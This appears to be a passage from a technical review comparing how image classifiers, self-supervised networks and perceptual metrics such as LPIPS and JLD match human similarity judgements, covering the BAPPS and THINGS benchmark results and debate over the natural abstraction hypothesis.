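To separate the influence of images from that of labels, Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs. For example, aeroplanes and dogs received one label, and cats and ships another. The features formed five clusters, as expected under collapse, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. They split each of the five clusters in two with an automatic clustering method, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten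 groups. It sorted new images into the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

Grouping by image content also appeared earlier in training than grouping by label. At an intermediate stage, the network had formed ten clusters that matched the original classes. The clusters that shared one of the five labels moved together in pairs only later. When Yang and colleagues instead split each class at random into two labels, the network again formed ten clusters before it began to separate the twenty labels.

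Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020) provide similar evidence on a larger scale in *Grafit*. They trained a network on ImageNet with only 127 broad labels, then classified each test image into one of the 1,000 original categories by finding the training images with the most similar features. This method was correct 54.7% of the time. Always choosing the right broad category and then guessing within it would be correct only 12.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 69.1% with training that also encouraged similar features for altered copies of the same photograph.

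These results show that information about finer classes survives, but matching human similarity judgements requires more than that. A clustering method can find two groups within a label even if the gap between them is tiny compared with the distances between images with different labels. In Yang and colleagues' network, dogs ended up closer to aeroplanes than to cats, because dogs and aeroplanes had the same label. The images were unchanged, but labels that cut across human categories made the network's groupings less like people's.

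When the broad labels made sense to people, the structure within each label did too. Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Within one group of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, while buses, pickup trucks and trains lay apart from them. In a group of invertebrates, crabs overlapped with lobsters. Because bicycles also look like motorcycles, this can't show whether the network relied on kind or on appearance. The finer structure appeared in two families of networks but not in a third, VGG, and it was stronger with some training settings than with others. Later experiments vary the breadth of the labels and measure agreement with people directly.

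### Would any good learner find the same groups?

If images contain enough structure to bring dogs and cats together without a shared label, perhaps almost any capable learner would find the same groups. The AI researcher John Wentworth proposed a strong version of this idea, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world capture so much of what matters for prediction that a wide variety of minds and machines should converge on them. The standard example is temperature, a single number that lets us predict how a gas will behave without tracking the motion of each molecule. "Dog" may be a similar summary, since knowing that an animal is a dog lets us predict a good deal about its body and behaviour.

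Saxe and colleagues give a mathematical condition for when a network will discover a category that nobody has labelled. Suppose that Kₒ items share K_f features, hidden among Nₒ items and N_f features in total. Each shared feature occurs with probability p in members of the category, while all other combinations of item and feature occur with the lower probability q. The coherence of the category is

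C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f),

and a deep linear network learns the category only if C is greater than 1. If the term in square brackets equals 1 and there are 1,000 items and 1,600 features, then KₒK_f must exceed about 1,265. A category of 40 items that share 40 features is coherent enough to be learned, since 40 × 40 = 1,600. By contrast, blue things may be numerous but have little in common except being blue, so their coherence is low. This supports the idea that some groups are there to be found, but it applies to a network that has to predict all of those features. A classifier with one-hot labels predicts only one fact about each image.

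*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post, argues more modestly that learners converge on similar concepts when they have similar data and face similar pressures, such as the need to compress what they observe. The post compares this to evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both need to move quickly through water, even though their ancestors were very different. Squid also live in water, but they have no backbone and evolved a different shape. Similarly, the agreement between learners can be real and useful but still break down when the architecture or the training changes.

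The post's main example is image classifiers that agree with people on ordinary photographs. A barely visible change to a picture of an apple can make such a classifier label it a toaster, so its concept of an apple differs from ours in ways that ordinary photographs don't reveal. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and made the white of the cloud into snow. On this view, human-like visual concepts depend on the network's design as well as the images.

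One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* questioned its distinction between convergence among learners and structure in the world. The commenter argued that these are two sides of the same phenomenon, since wings evolved repeatedly because physical laws restrict how anything can fly. Another commenter objected to the idea of natural abstractions because things form a cluster only relative to some way of measuring them. Colours that are close together when described by red, green and blue may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A defender replied that information theory can identify a concept without relying on any particular set of measurements, and the commenter answered that nobody has yet shown this in general. The objection matters for image similarity because a lizard can be grouped with the leaf by colour or with the dog because both are animals.

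Another objection is that convergence among AI systems may reflect people more than nature. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that current systems converge on the human-scale world as seen through human instruments and theories. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that networks trained separately on text, images and sound share a common structure, but reject the conclusion that this structure mirrors a fundamental reality. They note that the networks place pictures of dragons close to pictures of serpents and monsters, although dragons don't exist. Some of the common structure may also come from the training methods, or from data that were all produced under human conditions on Earth.

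This objection is stronger than it may seem for networks trained on photographs, because people decide what to photograph and usually put a recognisable object in the middle of the frame. Even a self-supervised network, which is trained without labels, learns from pictures that people selected. If its similarities match human judgements, labels weren't necessary for the match, but people's choices of what to photograph and how to frame it may still have helped.

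Work on linear networks gives another reason to doubt that good performance alone makes learners converge on similar representations. Braun and colleagues built a linear network that solved its task perfectly while its hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. They proved that neither accuracy on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs rules out such arrangements. Resistance to noise in the weights does rule them out, because it favours solutions in which the similarities between representations reflect the task. In simulations, they found the same pattern in non-linear networks.

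Ordinary training may push networks toward the same representation. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) studied deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. They proved that two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data, can learn the same representation up to a rotation, which leaves all cosines unchanged. Most equally good solutions don't have this property, so it comes from the training method rather than from success at the task. The proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can break down.

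### What linear theory leaves out

In Saxe and colleagues' model, each item is a single input that already identifies it, so the network never has to recognise a canary. A real classifier starts with pixels, and no weighted sum of pixels can pick out dogs in every pose and setting. Braun and colleagues allow inputs to overlap, but their network can't build a feature such as "has fur" from pixels either. The worked examples above started with fur and greenness as given features.

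The theory therefore does not specify which visual features the images share by the time they reach the later layers, although these features matter most for the second source of similarity. A one-hot classifier will tend to bring the lizard close to the dog if those layers receive information about eyes and limbs, and close to the leaf if they mostly receive information about colour and texture. The outcome depends on non-linear layers and on the training images, so researchers have to measure it. For the same reason, the figure of 0.27 illustrates how a similarity can arise and is not a prediction for any real network.

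These models also give each pair of items a fixed similarity, whereas people's judgements change with context. Saxe and colleagues list context-dependent computations among the things a linear network can't capture.

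## Comparing networks on distorted versions of one picture

Networks trained to classify images match people's choices between distorted patches better than hand-made formulas do, and self-supervised networks do almost as well. Training on labels gives a network no obvious reason to judge distortion as people do, since a photograph of a dog and a blurred copy have the same label and a classifier could ignore the blur.

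### The LPIPS distance

A network computes a representation at every layer, so comparing two patches requires a rule for combining the layers into one distance. Zhang and colleagues introduced a rule that much later work has adopted, called Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). In the networks they tested, each layer covers the picture with a grid of positions and computes a list of numbers at each one. Each entry in the list belongs to a channel, which responds to one kind of pattern wherever that pattern occurs. The distance between a patch x and an altered copy x₀ is

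d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₚ − ŷ⁰ₗₚ)‖²

Here ŷₗₚ is the list for x at position p of layer l, divided by its length, and ŷ⁰ₗₚ is the same for the altered copy. The list wₗ holds one weight per channel, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer.

Suppose a layer has two positions and two channels, and all weights are 1. At the first position, the original gives (3, 4) and the copy gives (4, 3). Dividing each by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.08. At the second position, the original gives (5, 0) and the copy gives (10, 0). Both become (1, 0), so the difference is 0. The layer's distance is the average of 0.08 and 0, which is 0.04. The full distance is the sum of these averages over the chosen layers.

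Because of the division, only the relative strengths of the channels at a position affect the result. With all weights at 1, the measure is zero-shot, and the value at each position is 2 − 2cos, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists. In the example, the cosine at the first position is 0.96, so the value is 2 − 1.92 = 0.08.

The weights allow a modest amount of fitting, with 1,152 of them for AlexNet, an early image classifier with five layers of this kind. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights to predict people's choices in BAPPS and didn't let any weight become negative, so a larger difference in a channel could never reduce the measured distance between two patches. The fitted weights were zero for about 80% of the channels in the first layer but only 28% in the fifth. People's choices therefore depended more on the combinations that later layers compute than on the simplest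 patterns.

### The 2018 results

Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of metric on the six BAPPS test sets. The scores below are the percentage of human choices that each metric matched. Guessing would score 50%, and the best possible score is between 78% and 84%.

| Metric | All six sets | Deliberate distortions | Output of real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel error | 63.2 | 68.9 | 60.3 |
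| FSIM, the best hand-made formula | 63.8 | 70.0 | 60.6 |
| Untrained network | 64.3 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| Features from k-means clustering | 66.6 | 74.8 | 62.5 |
| Four self-supervised networks | 67.2–68.4 | 73.6–76.8 | 63.6–64.4 |
| Three supervised networks | 67.0–68.9 | 75.7–78.0 | 62.6–65.0 |
| Networks fitted to human judgements | 69.2–70.2 | 78.7–81.4 | 64.0–65.3 |
| Typical person | 73.9 | 82.6 | 69.5 |

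The untrained network scored only slightly higher than FSIM, a formula that compares edges and similar local structure, so a layered design contributes little by itself. Setting each layer's filters to patterns common in photographs, using a clustering method called k-means, raised the score by 2.3 points over the untrained network without any labels or task. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet labels, gained 4.6 points. The best self-supervised network, BiGAN, gained 4.1 points by learning to generate realistic images and to map images back to the numbers that would generate them.

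Training clearly matters, but labels added at most half a point over the best network trained without them. Architecture had a larger effect. AlexNet scored 68.9%, while VGG, trained on the same labels, scored 67.0%, below all four self-supervised networks. Even the half-point advantage is uncertain, because Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025) repeated the test in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* and got 68.6% for AlexNet.

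Some of the networks' advantage over hand-made formulas comes from the kinds of distortion in BAPPS. On the older TID2013 images, AlexNet only came close to FSIM. On the ordinary edits in BAPPS, such as blur and warping, FSIM scored 61.4% and the three classifiers scored between 70.1% and 73.3%. Zhang and colleagues think the difference is probably due to shifts and warps, which the older formulas were not built to handle. Moving a patch by one pixel changes many pixel values, but people hardly notice. A network's later layers summarise larger areas of the picture, so a small shift affects them less. A network can learn this tolerance without learning to recognise what the picture shows.

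Zhang and colleagues concluded more broadly that "a good feature is a good feature". They compared AlexNet-type networks trained on different tasks and found that those with better features for classifying objects also tended to match people's choices on distortions (a correlation of 0.64). The correlation with finding objects in a scene was weaker, at 0.36, but performance on the two object tasks correlated at only 0.43. On this reading, human perception has its quirks because it developed to solve natural tasks, and a network that solves similar tasks acquires similar quirks. This fits the explanation that any good learner finds the same structure in images.

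Fitting networks directly to human judgements gave mixed results. Retraining all of AlexNet on the BAPPS choices raised its score on the deliberate distortions from 76.8% to 80.6%, close to the typical person's score. But on the output of real programs, which was not in the training data, the same retraining lowered the score from 65.0% to 64.3%. Keeping the object-recognition features and fitting only the channel weights raised it from 65.0% to 65.3%. Features learned for recognising objects therefore worked better on new kinds of damage than features retrained on similarity.

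### More accurate classifiers, lower scores

If features that are good for one task are good for all of them, a more accurate classifier should also match people's similarity judgments better. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022), Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues tested this on 722 networks trained on ImageNet labels. They varied the networks' depth and width, the length of training and several other settings. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the BAPPS patches.

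As networks became more accurate, their BAPPS scores first rose, as Zhang and colleagues would expect, and then fell. Past the peak, the correlation between accuracy and score was −0.84. Among ResNets, a widely used family of classifiers named by their number of layers, ResNet-6 scored 69.1%, slightly above AlexNet, while the much more accurate ResNet-200 scored 67.6%. ResNet-3 scored about the same as ResNet-200, although its accuracy was 45 percentage points lower.

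The same rise and fall occurs within a single training run. ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 reached their best BAPPS scores within the first few passes through the training images, when ResNets classify only 15–25% of new photographs correctly. Stopping ResNet-200's training then raised its score from 67.6% to 69.5%. Later in training, each jump in its accuracy came with a drop in its BAPPS score. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, reached their best BAPPS scores later, after about 60 passes, when their accuracy was 40–50%.

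Other changes that reduced accuracy, such as making the networks narrower, usually raised the score too, but dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, lowered both accuracy and the score. Label smoothing, which replaces the 1 and the 0s in a one-hot label with less extreme numbers, changed accuracy too little to reveal any peak.

A ResNet-6 that stopped training early achieved the study's highest score, 70.2%, with a distance that averages each channel over the whole patch before comparing the patches. The best score with the standard LPIPS formula was 69.7%. The 70.2% equals the best 2018 result for a network trained on the human judgements in BAPPS, although ResNet-6 was trained only on ImageNet labels. The comparison slightly favours ResNet-6, because Kumar and colleagues used BAPPS scores to choose the best stopping point.

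Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall, and none of them accounted for it:

- **The distance formula.** LPIPS compares patches position by position, which may be misleading if something has moved. Two distances that compare whole patches gave better scores but the same rise and fall. Fitting weights to human judgements narrowed the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8.
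- **The choice of layers.** Accurate networks might keep their best features in one layer, where the other layers drown them out. Of the four layers tested, the third was best at every depth, but even there the deeper networks scored worse.
- **Fine detail.** Accurate networks might rely too much on fine detail. In fact, ResNet-6 relied on it more than ResNet-200 did.
- **Skip connections.** These shortcuts carry information past some of a ResNet's layers and make its features less varied. Removing them left the pattern unchanged.
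- **Sensitivity to distortions.** A distorted dog is still a dog, so an accurate classifier might stop responding to distortions.
- **Class granularity.** Learning to separate 1,000 classes, many of them very similar, might cost a network some of its more general features.

To test sensitivity, Kumar and colleagues took the triplets on which all five people agreed and measured the average margin by which the network placed the rejected patch farther from the original than the chosen patch. In ResNet-200, this margin stayed roughly constant during training while the BAPPS score fell. This is evidence against a general loss of sensitivity, but the individual distances could still have become more scattered, which would put more pairs in the wrong order without changing the average margin.

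To test the effect of class granularity, ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 were trained on random subsets of 50 to 900 ImageNet classes. The gap between the two networks narrowed as the number of classes fell, but ResNet-6 stayed ahead. Detailed labels may therefore explain part of the fall, but it's hard to be sure because the subsets with fewer classes also had fewer photographs.

These results rule out the simplest label explanation, that a network matches people more closely the better it learns the labels. For distortions, this is true only up to a fairly low accuracy. The results also limit the claim that "a good feature is a good feature", which Zhang and colleagues based on networks that were weak by later standards. All 722 networks learned from labels, so the study can't show whether labels cause the match with people to fall at higher accuracy or whether long training on any task would do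 the same.

### Sensitivity to stripes

None of this explains why features learned for recognition match people's sense of damage. One proposal is that the features respond most to the same patterns as human vision does. Psychologists measure human sensitivity with gratings, which are regular patterns of light and dark stripes. The contrast sensitivity function records how faint a grating people can detect at each stripe width. Sensitivity typically peaks at about 6 to 8 light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field and falls off for finer and coarser stripes. Damage at that scale is easier to notice than equally strong damage at other scales.

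*Human perception in computer vision* (2017) found that one network's final layer responded about equally to a fine grating at full contrast and a grating with stripes six times as wide at 18% contrast. Like people, the network needed more contrast for the finer stripes.

Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, used gratings to predict which channels of a classifier would be most useful for judging image quality. They gave each channel two scores. The first is

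μ₁ = Σ_f CSF(f) × |∂a/∂f|,

where f is the fineness of the stripes, a is the channel's average response and CSF(f) is human sensitivity. It is high if the response changes steeply where people are most sensitive. The second is

μ₂ = Σ_θ (a(θ) − a_max)²,

where θ is the angle of the stripes and a_max is the strongest response at any angle. It is high if the channel responds to some angles much more than to others, as cells in the first visual area of the brain do. Multiplying the two scores, after dividing each by its total over the layer, gives the channel's "perceptual efficacy".

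Across several classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG, groups of channels with high perceptual efficacy matched human judgements better than groups with low efficacy. This held for ratings of image quality and for both BAPPS tasks. A small group of the best channels could match human judgements better than the whole layer did.

The result supports the proposal, but the scoring method may partly explain it. Doubling all of a channel's responses doubles μ₁ and quadruples μ₂, so a high score can reflect strong responses as well as tuning that resembles human vision. The low-scoring groups may include channels that barely respond to anything. All the networks were also classifiers, so the study can't show whether the tuning depends on labels.

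There are signs that networks can develop some human-like perception without human labels. *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) describes two earlier reports of contrast sensitivity functions emerging in deep networks. One was an attempt to explain why networks trained on low-level visual tasks are subject to some of the same brightness and colour illusions as people. Low-level tasks such as removing noise need no category labels.

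### A metric from a self-supervised network

*JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) introduces a more recent metric, the Jacobian Lens Distance (JLD), which uses the small version of DINOv2, a self-supervised network trained without labels. The network's early features keep local detail but respond to many changes that people hardly notice. Its final output responds more selectively but has lost much of the detail. JLD therefore measures changes in the early features and counts only those that tend to affect the output.

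After the first of DINOv2's 12 blocks of layers, each small square of the picture has a list of 384 numbers, h. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each number in the network's output z changes when each number in h changes slightly. Saini and colleagues averaged JᵀJ over crops from 100 unlabelled photographs to get a single table, M. For a small change δ in the early features, δᵀMδ is the average squared change in the output. They kept the 64 directions in which this is largest and stored them in a table U. These directions account for 76.5% of the total sensitivity. For two images x and y with N squares each, the distance is

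D(x, y) = √[(1/N) Σₜ ‖Uᵀ(hₜ(x) − hₜ(y))‖²] + ½[1 − cos(z(x), z(y))],

where t runs over the squares. The first term measures local changes, and the second captures changes to the whole picture, such as a shift in colour. Before computing either, a fixed filter blurs the colour but not the brightness, because people see fine colour detail poorly.

The raw early features had an average rank correlation of 0.772 with human ratings on four databases of distorted photographs, including TID2013. Keeping 64 random directions left the correlation unchanged, while keeping the 64 directions that most affect the output raised it to 0.905. Adding the filter and the second term raised it to 0.926, compared with 0.802 for LPIPS based on VGG. The network's output thus indicates which changes matter to people, even though no person labelled the training images. However, the hand-made formula VSI reached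 0.915 on the same databases, so a high score there doesn't require learned features.

JLD also depends partly on human judgements. Saini and colleagues used human ratings to choose among 245 versions of the metric, and TID2013 influenced the design of the colour filter, although nobody fitted U to human judgements.

On BAPPS, JLD matched 82.1% of human choices for distortions produced by neural networks. AlexNet-based LPIPS matched 82.4%, and DreamSim, the metric that Fu and colleagues trained on human judgements, matched 82.6%. But this is the easiest of the six test sets. An untrained network scored 80.7% on it in 2018, and the typical person scores 84.4%. JLD scored lower on the other sets, including 68.1% on ordinary edits and 59.5% on sharpened video. Its average over all six sets is about 67.1%, slightly below the self-supervised networks of 2018.

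Saini and colleagues also fitted a separate version of the lens, the part of JLD that selects directions, for each of 14 networks. They compared these versions on human ratings from two databases. The ten self-supervised networks had average rank correlations between 0.871 and 0.913. The two image-text models, CLIP and SigLIP 2, reached 0.828 and 0.859, and the supervised networks VGG16 and ConvNeXt reached 0.813 and 0.765. Labels and captions gave no visible advantage, but this isn't a controlled comparison, since the networks differ in size, design and training images. The difference was also much smaller without the lens, with the best raw features scoring 0.802 for VGG16 and 0.807 for the small DINOv2.

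In tests with gratings, the lens for DINOv2 showed several human-like traits. Like people, it was less sensitive to fine diagonal stripes than to horizontal and vertical ones, although the raw features showed no such difference. It also responded less to a faint pattern on a textured background, where people find such patterns harder to see. But its sensitivity to brightness peaked at coarser stripes than human sensitivity does, and before filtering it responded too strongly to fine colour patterns. A network can therefore develop some human-like sensitivities without labels, though not the full contrast sensitivity function.

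A metric trained without labels can still match human judgements poorly. Seidler and colleagues trained a network to predict which small changes to an image people would fail to notice, such as slight shifts in position or colour. They defined these changes themselves, using what is known about human vision. The resulting metric, SUSS, scored 60.5% on BAPPS, below the 62.9% they measured for a standard formula based on pixel error. Further training on BAPPS images and judgements raised it to 64.3%. SUSS compares pixels directly, after a transformation that depends on the image, so its low score may be due more to this design than to the training signal.

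### How much texture and colour can explain

A metric can also do fairly well on BAPPS without a network. *A new Image Similarity Metric* (Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026) describes one called EDOKS, built from two hand-made measures. The texture measure applies 24 filters that respond to stripes at four scales and six angles, and groups the results into a summary of each image's textures. It then computes the least work needed to turn one summary into the other, as if moving piles of earth. The colour measure averages the difference between corresponding pixels in Oklab, a colour system in which equal distances are meant to look equally different. Both measures produce maps of where two images differ, so a user can see what led to a score.

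EDOKS matched 72% of human choices on the deliberate distortions in BAPPS. Its texture measure alone matched 71% and its colour measure alone 69%. On the same sets in 2018, FSIM scored 70.0%, k-means features 74.8% and AlexNet 76.8%. When people judged whether two patches were the same, EDOKS had a rank correlation of 0.54 with their answers, compared with 0.63 for LPIPS. Learned features are clearly better, but texture and colour account for much of the agreement between networks and people.

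All three patches in a BAPPS triplet come from the same part of the same photograph, so an object label can't indicate which copy is closer to the original, and knowledge about categories can do little to improve a score. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), a study of training objectives, accordingly uses BAPPS to measure only low-level similarity.

The half-point advantage of labels in 2018 was measured on blur, noise and similar damage, so it doesn't show how much labels matter for grouping a dog with a lizard. A metric such as EDOKS, which uses only texture and colour, would probably place a green lizard closer to a leaf than to a dog, and this would not lower its BAPPS score.

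## Comparing networks on pictures of different objects

When people compare a picture of a dog with one of a lizard or a leaf, they rely more on what the pictures show than on how sharp or noisy they are. Networks agree with people only partly on such comparisons, and the training signal matters more than it does for distorted patches. How much labels seem to matter depends on whether researchers first fit a network's distances to human answers, and on whether they ask about broad groups or single objects.

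### Ratings of animals, fruit and furniture

Peterson and colleagues compared their six sets of human ratings with four classifiers trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG and a ResNet. The four matched the ratings about equally well, with VGG slightly ahead. BiGAN, the self-supervised network that nearly equalled AlexNet on distorted patches, matched them less well than hand-made descriptions of edges and local patterns did. This may be partly because Peterson and colleagues used only BiGAN's final summary of each picture, a list of 200 numbers.

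In people's ratings, the animals formed distinct clusters and a sensible family tree, but VGG's features showed neither. When Peterson and colleagues used these features to sort animal pictures into three groups, primates ended up with four-legged animals, and small land animals with sea animals.

They then tested whether the features contained the right information with the wrong emphasis. They gave each feature k a weight wₖ and modelled the similarity of images i and j as

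sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ,

where fᵢₖ is the value of feature k for image i. They chose the weights that best predicted people's ratings, with a penalty on large weights. This is a simpler fit than a full linear probe, because it can stretch or shrink features but not mix them. The table shows the share of variance that VGG explained.

| Image set | Original features | Reweighted, tested on new images | Reliability of human ratings |
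|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 74% | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 51% | 58% | 0.83 |
| Various | 37% | 54% | 0.70 |
| Fruits | 27% | 36% | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 27% | 35% | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 19% | 35% | 0.65 |

The paper's headline results are higher, such as 67% for furniture, but they come from a test that used new pairings of previously used images. With new images, there is still a gain, but it is much smaller.

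The weights also carried over badly from one kind of object to another. Weights fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variance for furniture, compared with 19% for the original features. Peterson and colleagues expected this, since 120 animals can show the value of only some of the thousands of features. People may also attend to different properties when they compare chairs than when they compare monkeys.

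Within a domain, the reweighted similarities did predict which groupings of new pictures people would find easier to learn. Peterson and colleagues sorted new pictures from the same six domains into two, three or four groups, using the original VGG similarities, the reweighted ones or the hand-made features. They then had 2,880 people learn the groups by trial and error. People learned groups based on the reweighted similarities more easily than groups based on the original ones, and found groups based on the hand-made features by far the hardest.

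### Networks against lists of words

*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) compared neural networks with plain verbal descriptions of the same pictures. Sixteen people arranged 92 images of people, animals, natural objects and man-made objects by similarity on a screen. Fifteen others listed visual features of the pictures, such as "eye", "red" or "curved", and categories, such as "face" or "animal". A third group judged which words applied to which picture.

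Each word gives a crude measure of the difference between two pictures, which is 0 if the word applies to both or neither and 1 if it applies to only one. Jozwik and colleagues combined 120 features into one model and 114 categories into another. They fitted a weight for each word to people's arrangements of 84 images and tested the weighted model on the remaining eight, repeating this until they had predictions for all pairs. They treated the layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 in the same way.

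In each network, the last layer, which holds the class scores, matched people better than the other layers did. Both last layers beat the models built from colours, textures and contours, but only AlexNet's beat the model that combined all the visual features. The category model beat every layer of both networks and came close to the noise ceiling. VGG-16 matched people no better than AlexNet did, although its error rate on ImageNet is much lower (29.5% against 42.6%).

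This matters for the label explanation because both networks had learned from over a million human labels and still lacked category information. Adding the category words to a network's last layer improved its predictions. The last layer added nothing to predictions from the category words alone, so the words already covered what the networks had captured about human similarity.

One reason may be how specific the labels are. A model built only from subordinate categories, such as "great dane", couldn't explain people's arrangements, while basic and superordinate categories could. Jozwik and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's 1,000 categories may not match the categories people find important, and that training on categories such as faces and animals might help. If so, labels do shape similarity in networks, but ImageNet's are the wrong ones for matching people's judgments.

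The category model had some advantages, however. Its words came from people who had already recognised the objects, so it never had to work from pixels. Fifteen of the 16 participants also said they had arranged the pictures by category. Both networks were trained with labels, so the study can't show whether a network trained without them would have lacked more of this information or the same amount.

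### More accurate classifiers are no closer to people

With only a few networks, it is hard to separate the effect of the training signal from the effects of size and design. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared more than 70 networks on the THINGS odd-one-out choices, where guessing scores 33.3% and the ceiling is 67.2%. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its agreement with people was only 0.099, so accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation in agreement.

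Muttenthaler and colleagues made 50,000 artificial odd-one-out triplets from CIFAR-100, each with two pictures from one of its 20 official groups and one from another group. On these triplets, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to pick the odd one out more accurately, with a correlation of 0.70. Better classifiers are therefore better at recovering official groups such as "vehicles", so the odd-one-out format doesn't explain why they come no closer to the groupings that people make when free to choose.

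Design and size had almost no effect either. Among networks with the same training objective, a version of the small MobileNet-V2 was 74.7% accurate on ImageNet and matched 50.7% of human choices. The much larger NASNet-L was 80.8% accurate and matched 51.7%. Even AlexNet, with an accuracy of 56.5%, matched 50.5%.

The training objective mattered much more. The networks in the next table are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs, but with different objectives. For the self-supervised networks, the table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier added after training.

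| Training objective | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot agreement | Agreement with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cosine version | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Labels, standard version | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| Labels, with a penalty on large logits | 77.7% | 47.7% | 54.2% |
| MoCo-v2, contrastive | 66.4% | 47.9% | 55.9% |
| SimCLR, contrastive | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| Barlow Twins, non-contrastive | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
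| SwAV, non-contrastive | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| RotNet, predicts rotation | 54.9% | 39.8% | 50.8% |
| Jigsaw, reassembles pieces | 48.6% | 39.6% | 50.1% |

Contrastive networks learn to represent two altered copies of a photograph similarly and copies of different photographs differently. Non-contrastive networks learn only to match copies of the same photograph. They classify ImageNet better than the contrastive networks here but agree less with people about which pictures are similar, so Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that contrasting different pictures during training improves agreement with people.

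Labels gave an advantage of about three points over the best self-supervised network, which is smaller than the differences among networks trained on the same labels. A ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing matched 45.8% of choices, fewer than the two contrastive networks, which were trained without labels. The comparison also slightly favours the supervised networks, because Muttenthaler and colleagues reported the better of two layers for those networks and used a single layer for the others.

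Training data mattered too. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, scored 38.3% when trained on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories and 44.6% when trained on the full ImageNet, which has many more images and categories. A far larger vision transformer, trained on about three billion images in roughly 30,000 classes, reached 53.9%. These comparisons change the number of images and the labels together, so they can't separate the effects of the two. More data also isn't always enough, since networks trained on ecoset, an image collection designed to suit human perception, matched people less well than networks trained on ImageNet.

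### Logits and the penultimate layer

In networks trained with the standard label objective, the logits consistently matched human similarity judgements better than the penultimate layer did. Each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate features, so the logits together are a linear transformation of those features, much like a linear probe but fitted to labels instead of similarity judgements. The logits describe a picture by how strongly it resembles each of 1,000 named categories, so a photograph of a wolf may get high scores for several breeds of dog. Describing pictures in terms of human categories apparently brings the distances between them closer to those in human judgements.

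This is some of the better evidence here that labels shape similarity, but with other label objectives, the penultimate layer often did better than the logits. It also nearly always did better once Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a probe. The step to the logits therefore seems to improve how information is weighted but lose some of it.

### What a linear probe recovers

The probe replaces each picture's features x with Wx, where W is a table of adjustable numbers. The similarity of pictures i and j becomes Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ), the plain sum of products. For a triplet of pictures i, j and k, the modelled probability that a person pairs i with j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

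p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

Fitting means finding the W that minimises

−(1/n) Σ log p(people's pair) + λ‖W‖²,

where the sum runs over n human choices and λ sets the penalty on large adjustments. Suppose the similarities are 2 for dog and cat, 1 for dog and candelabra, and 0 for cat and candelabra. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the person paired the dog with the cat, the triplet adds −log 0.67 = 0.41 to the sum. If they paired the cat with the candelabra, it adds 2.41, and fitting would push those two pictures closer together.

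Muttenthaler and colleagues split the objects so that no object used for testing was also used for fitting. They had to drop every triplet that mixed the two groups, which left about 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing.

The probe raised agreement for every kind of network. SimCLR, which was trained without labels, reached 56.4%, slightly above the standard supervised ResNet-50 at 56.0%. It therefore contained as much linearly recoverable information about human groupings as the supervised network, but its distances gave that information less weight. At least for the ImageNet photographs, this difference in weighting seems to explain the three-point advantage that labels had without the probe.

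Image-text networks gained the most from fitting. CLIP's ViT-L/14 matched only 46.7% of people's choices before fitting, fewer than a standard ResNet-50, and 60.6% after. The image-text networks and the network trained on three billion labelled images all reached about 60% to 61.5%, roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. VICE, a statistical model fitted directly to people's choices, reaches about 64%, but it works only for pictures that people have already judged. The image-text networks had trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, with little difference in the result, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap.

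This probe was fitted only to THINGS choices, but it also improved agreement on both multi-arrangement datasets, which came from other people and a different task. The weights that Peterson and colleagues fitted to one domain at a time did not generalize in this way. THINGS covers many kinds of object, which probably helps.

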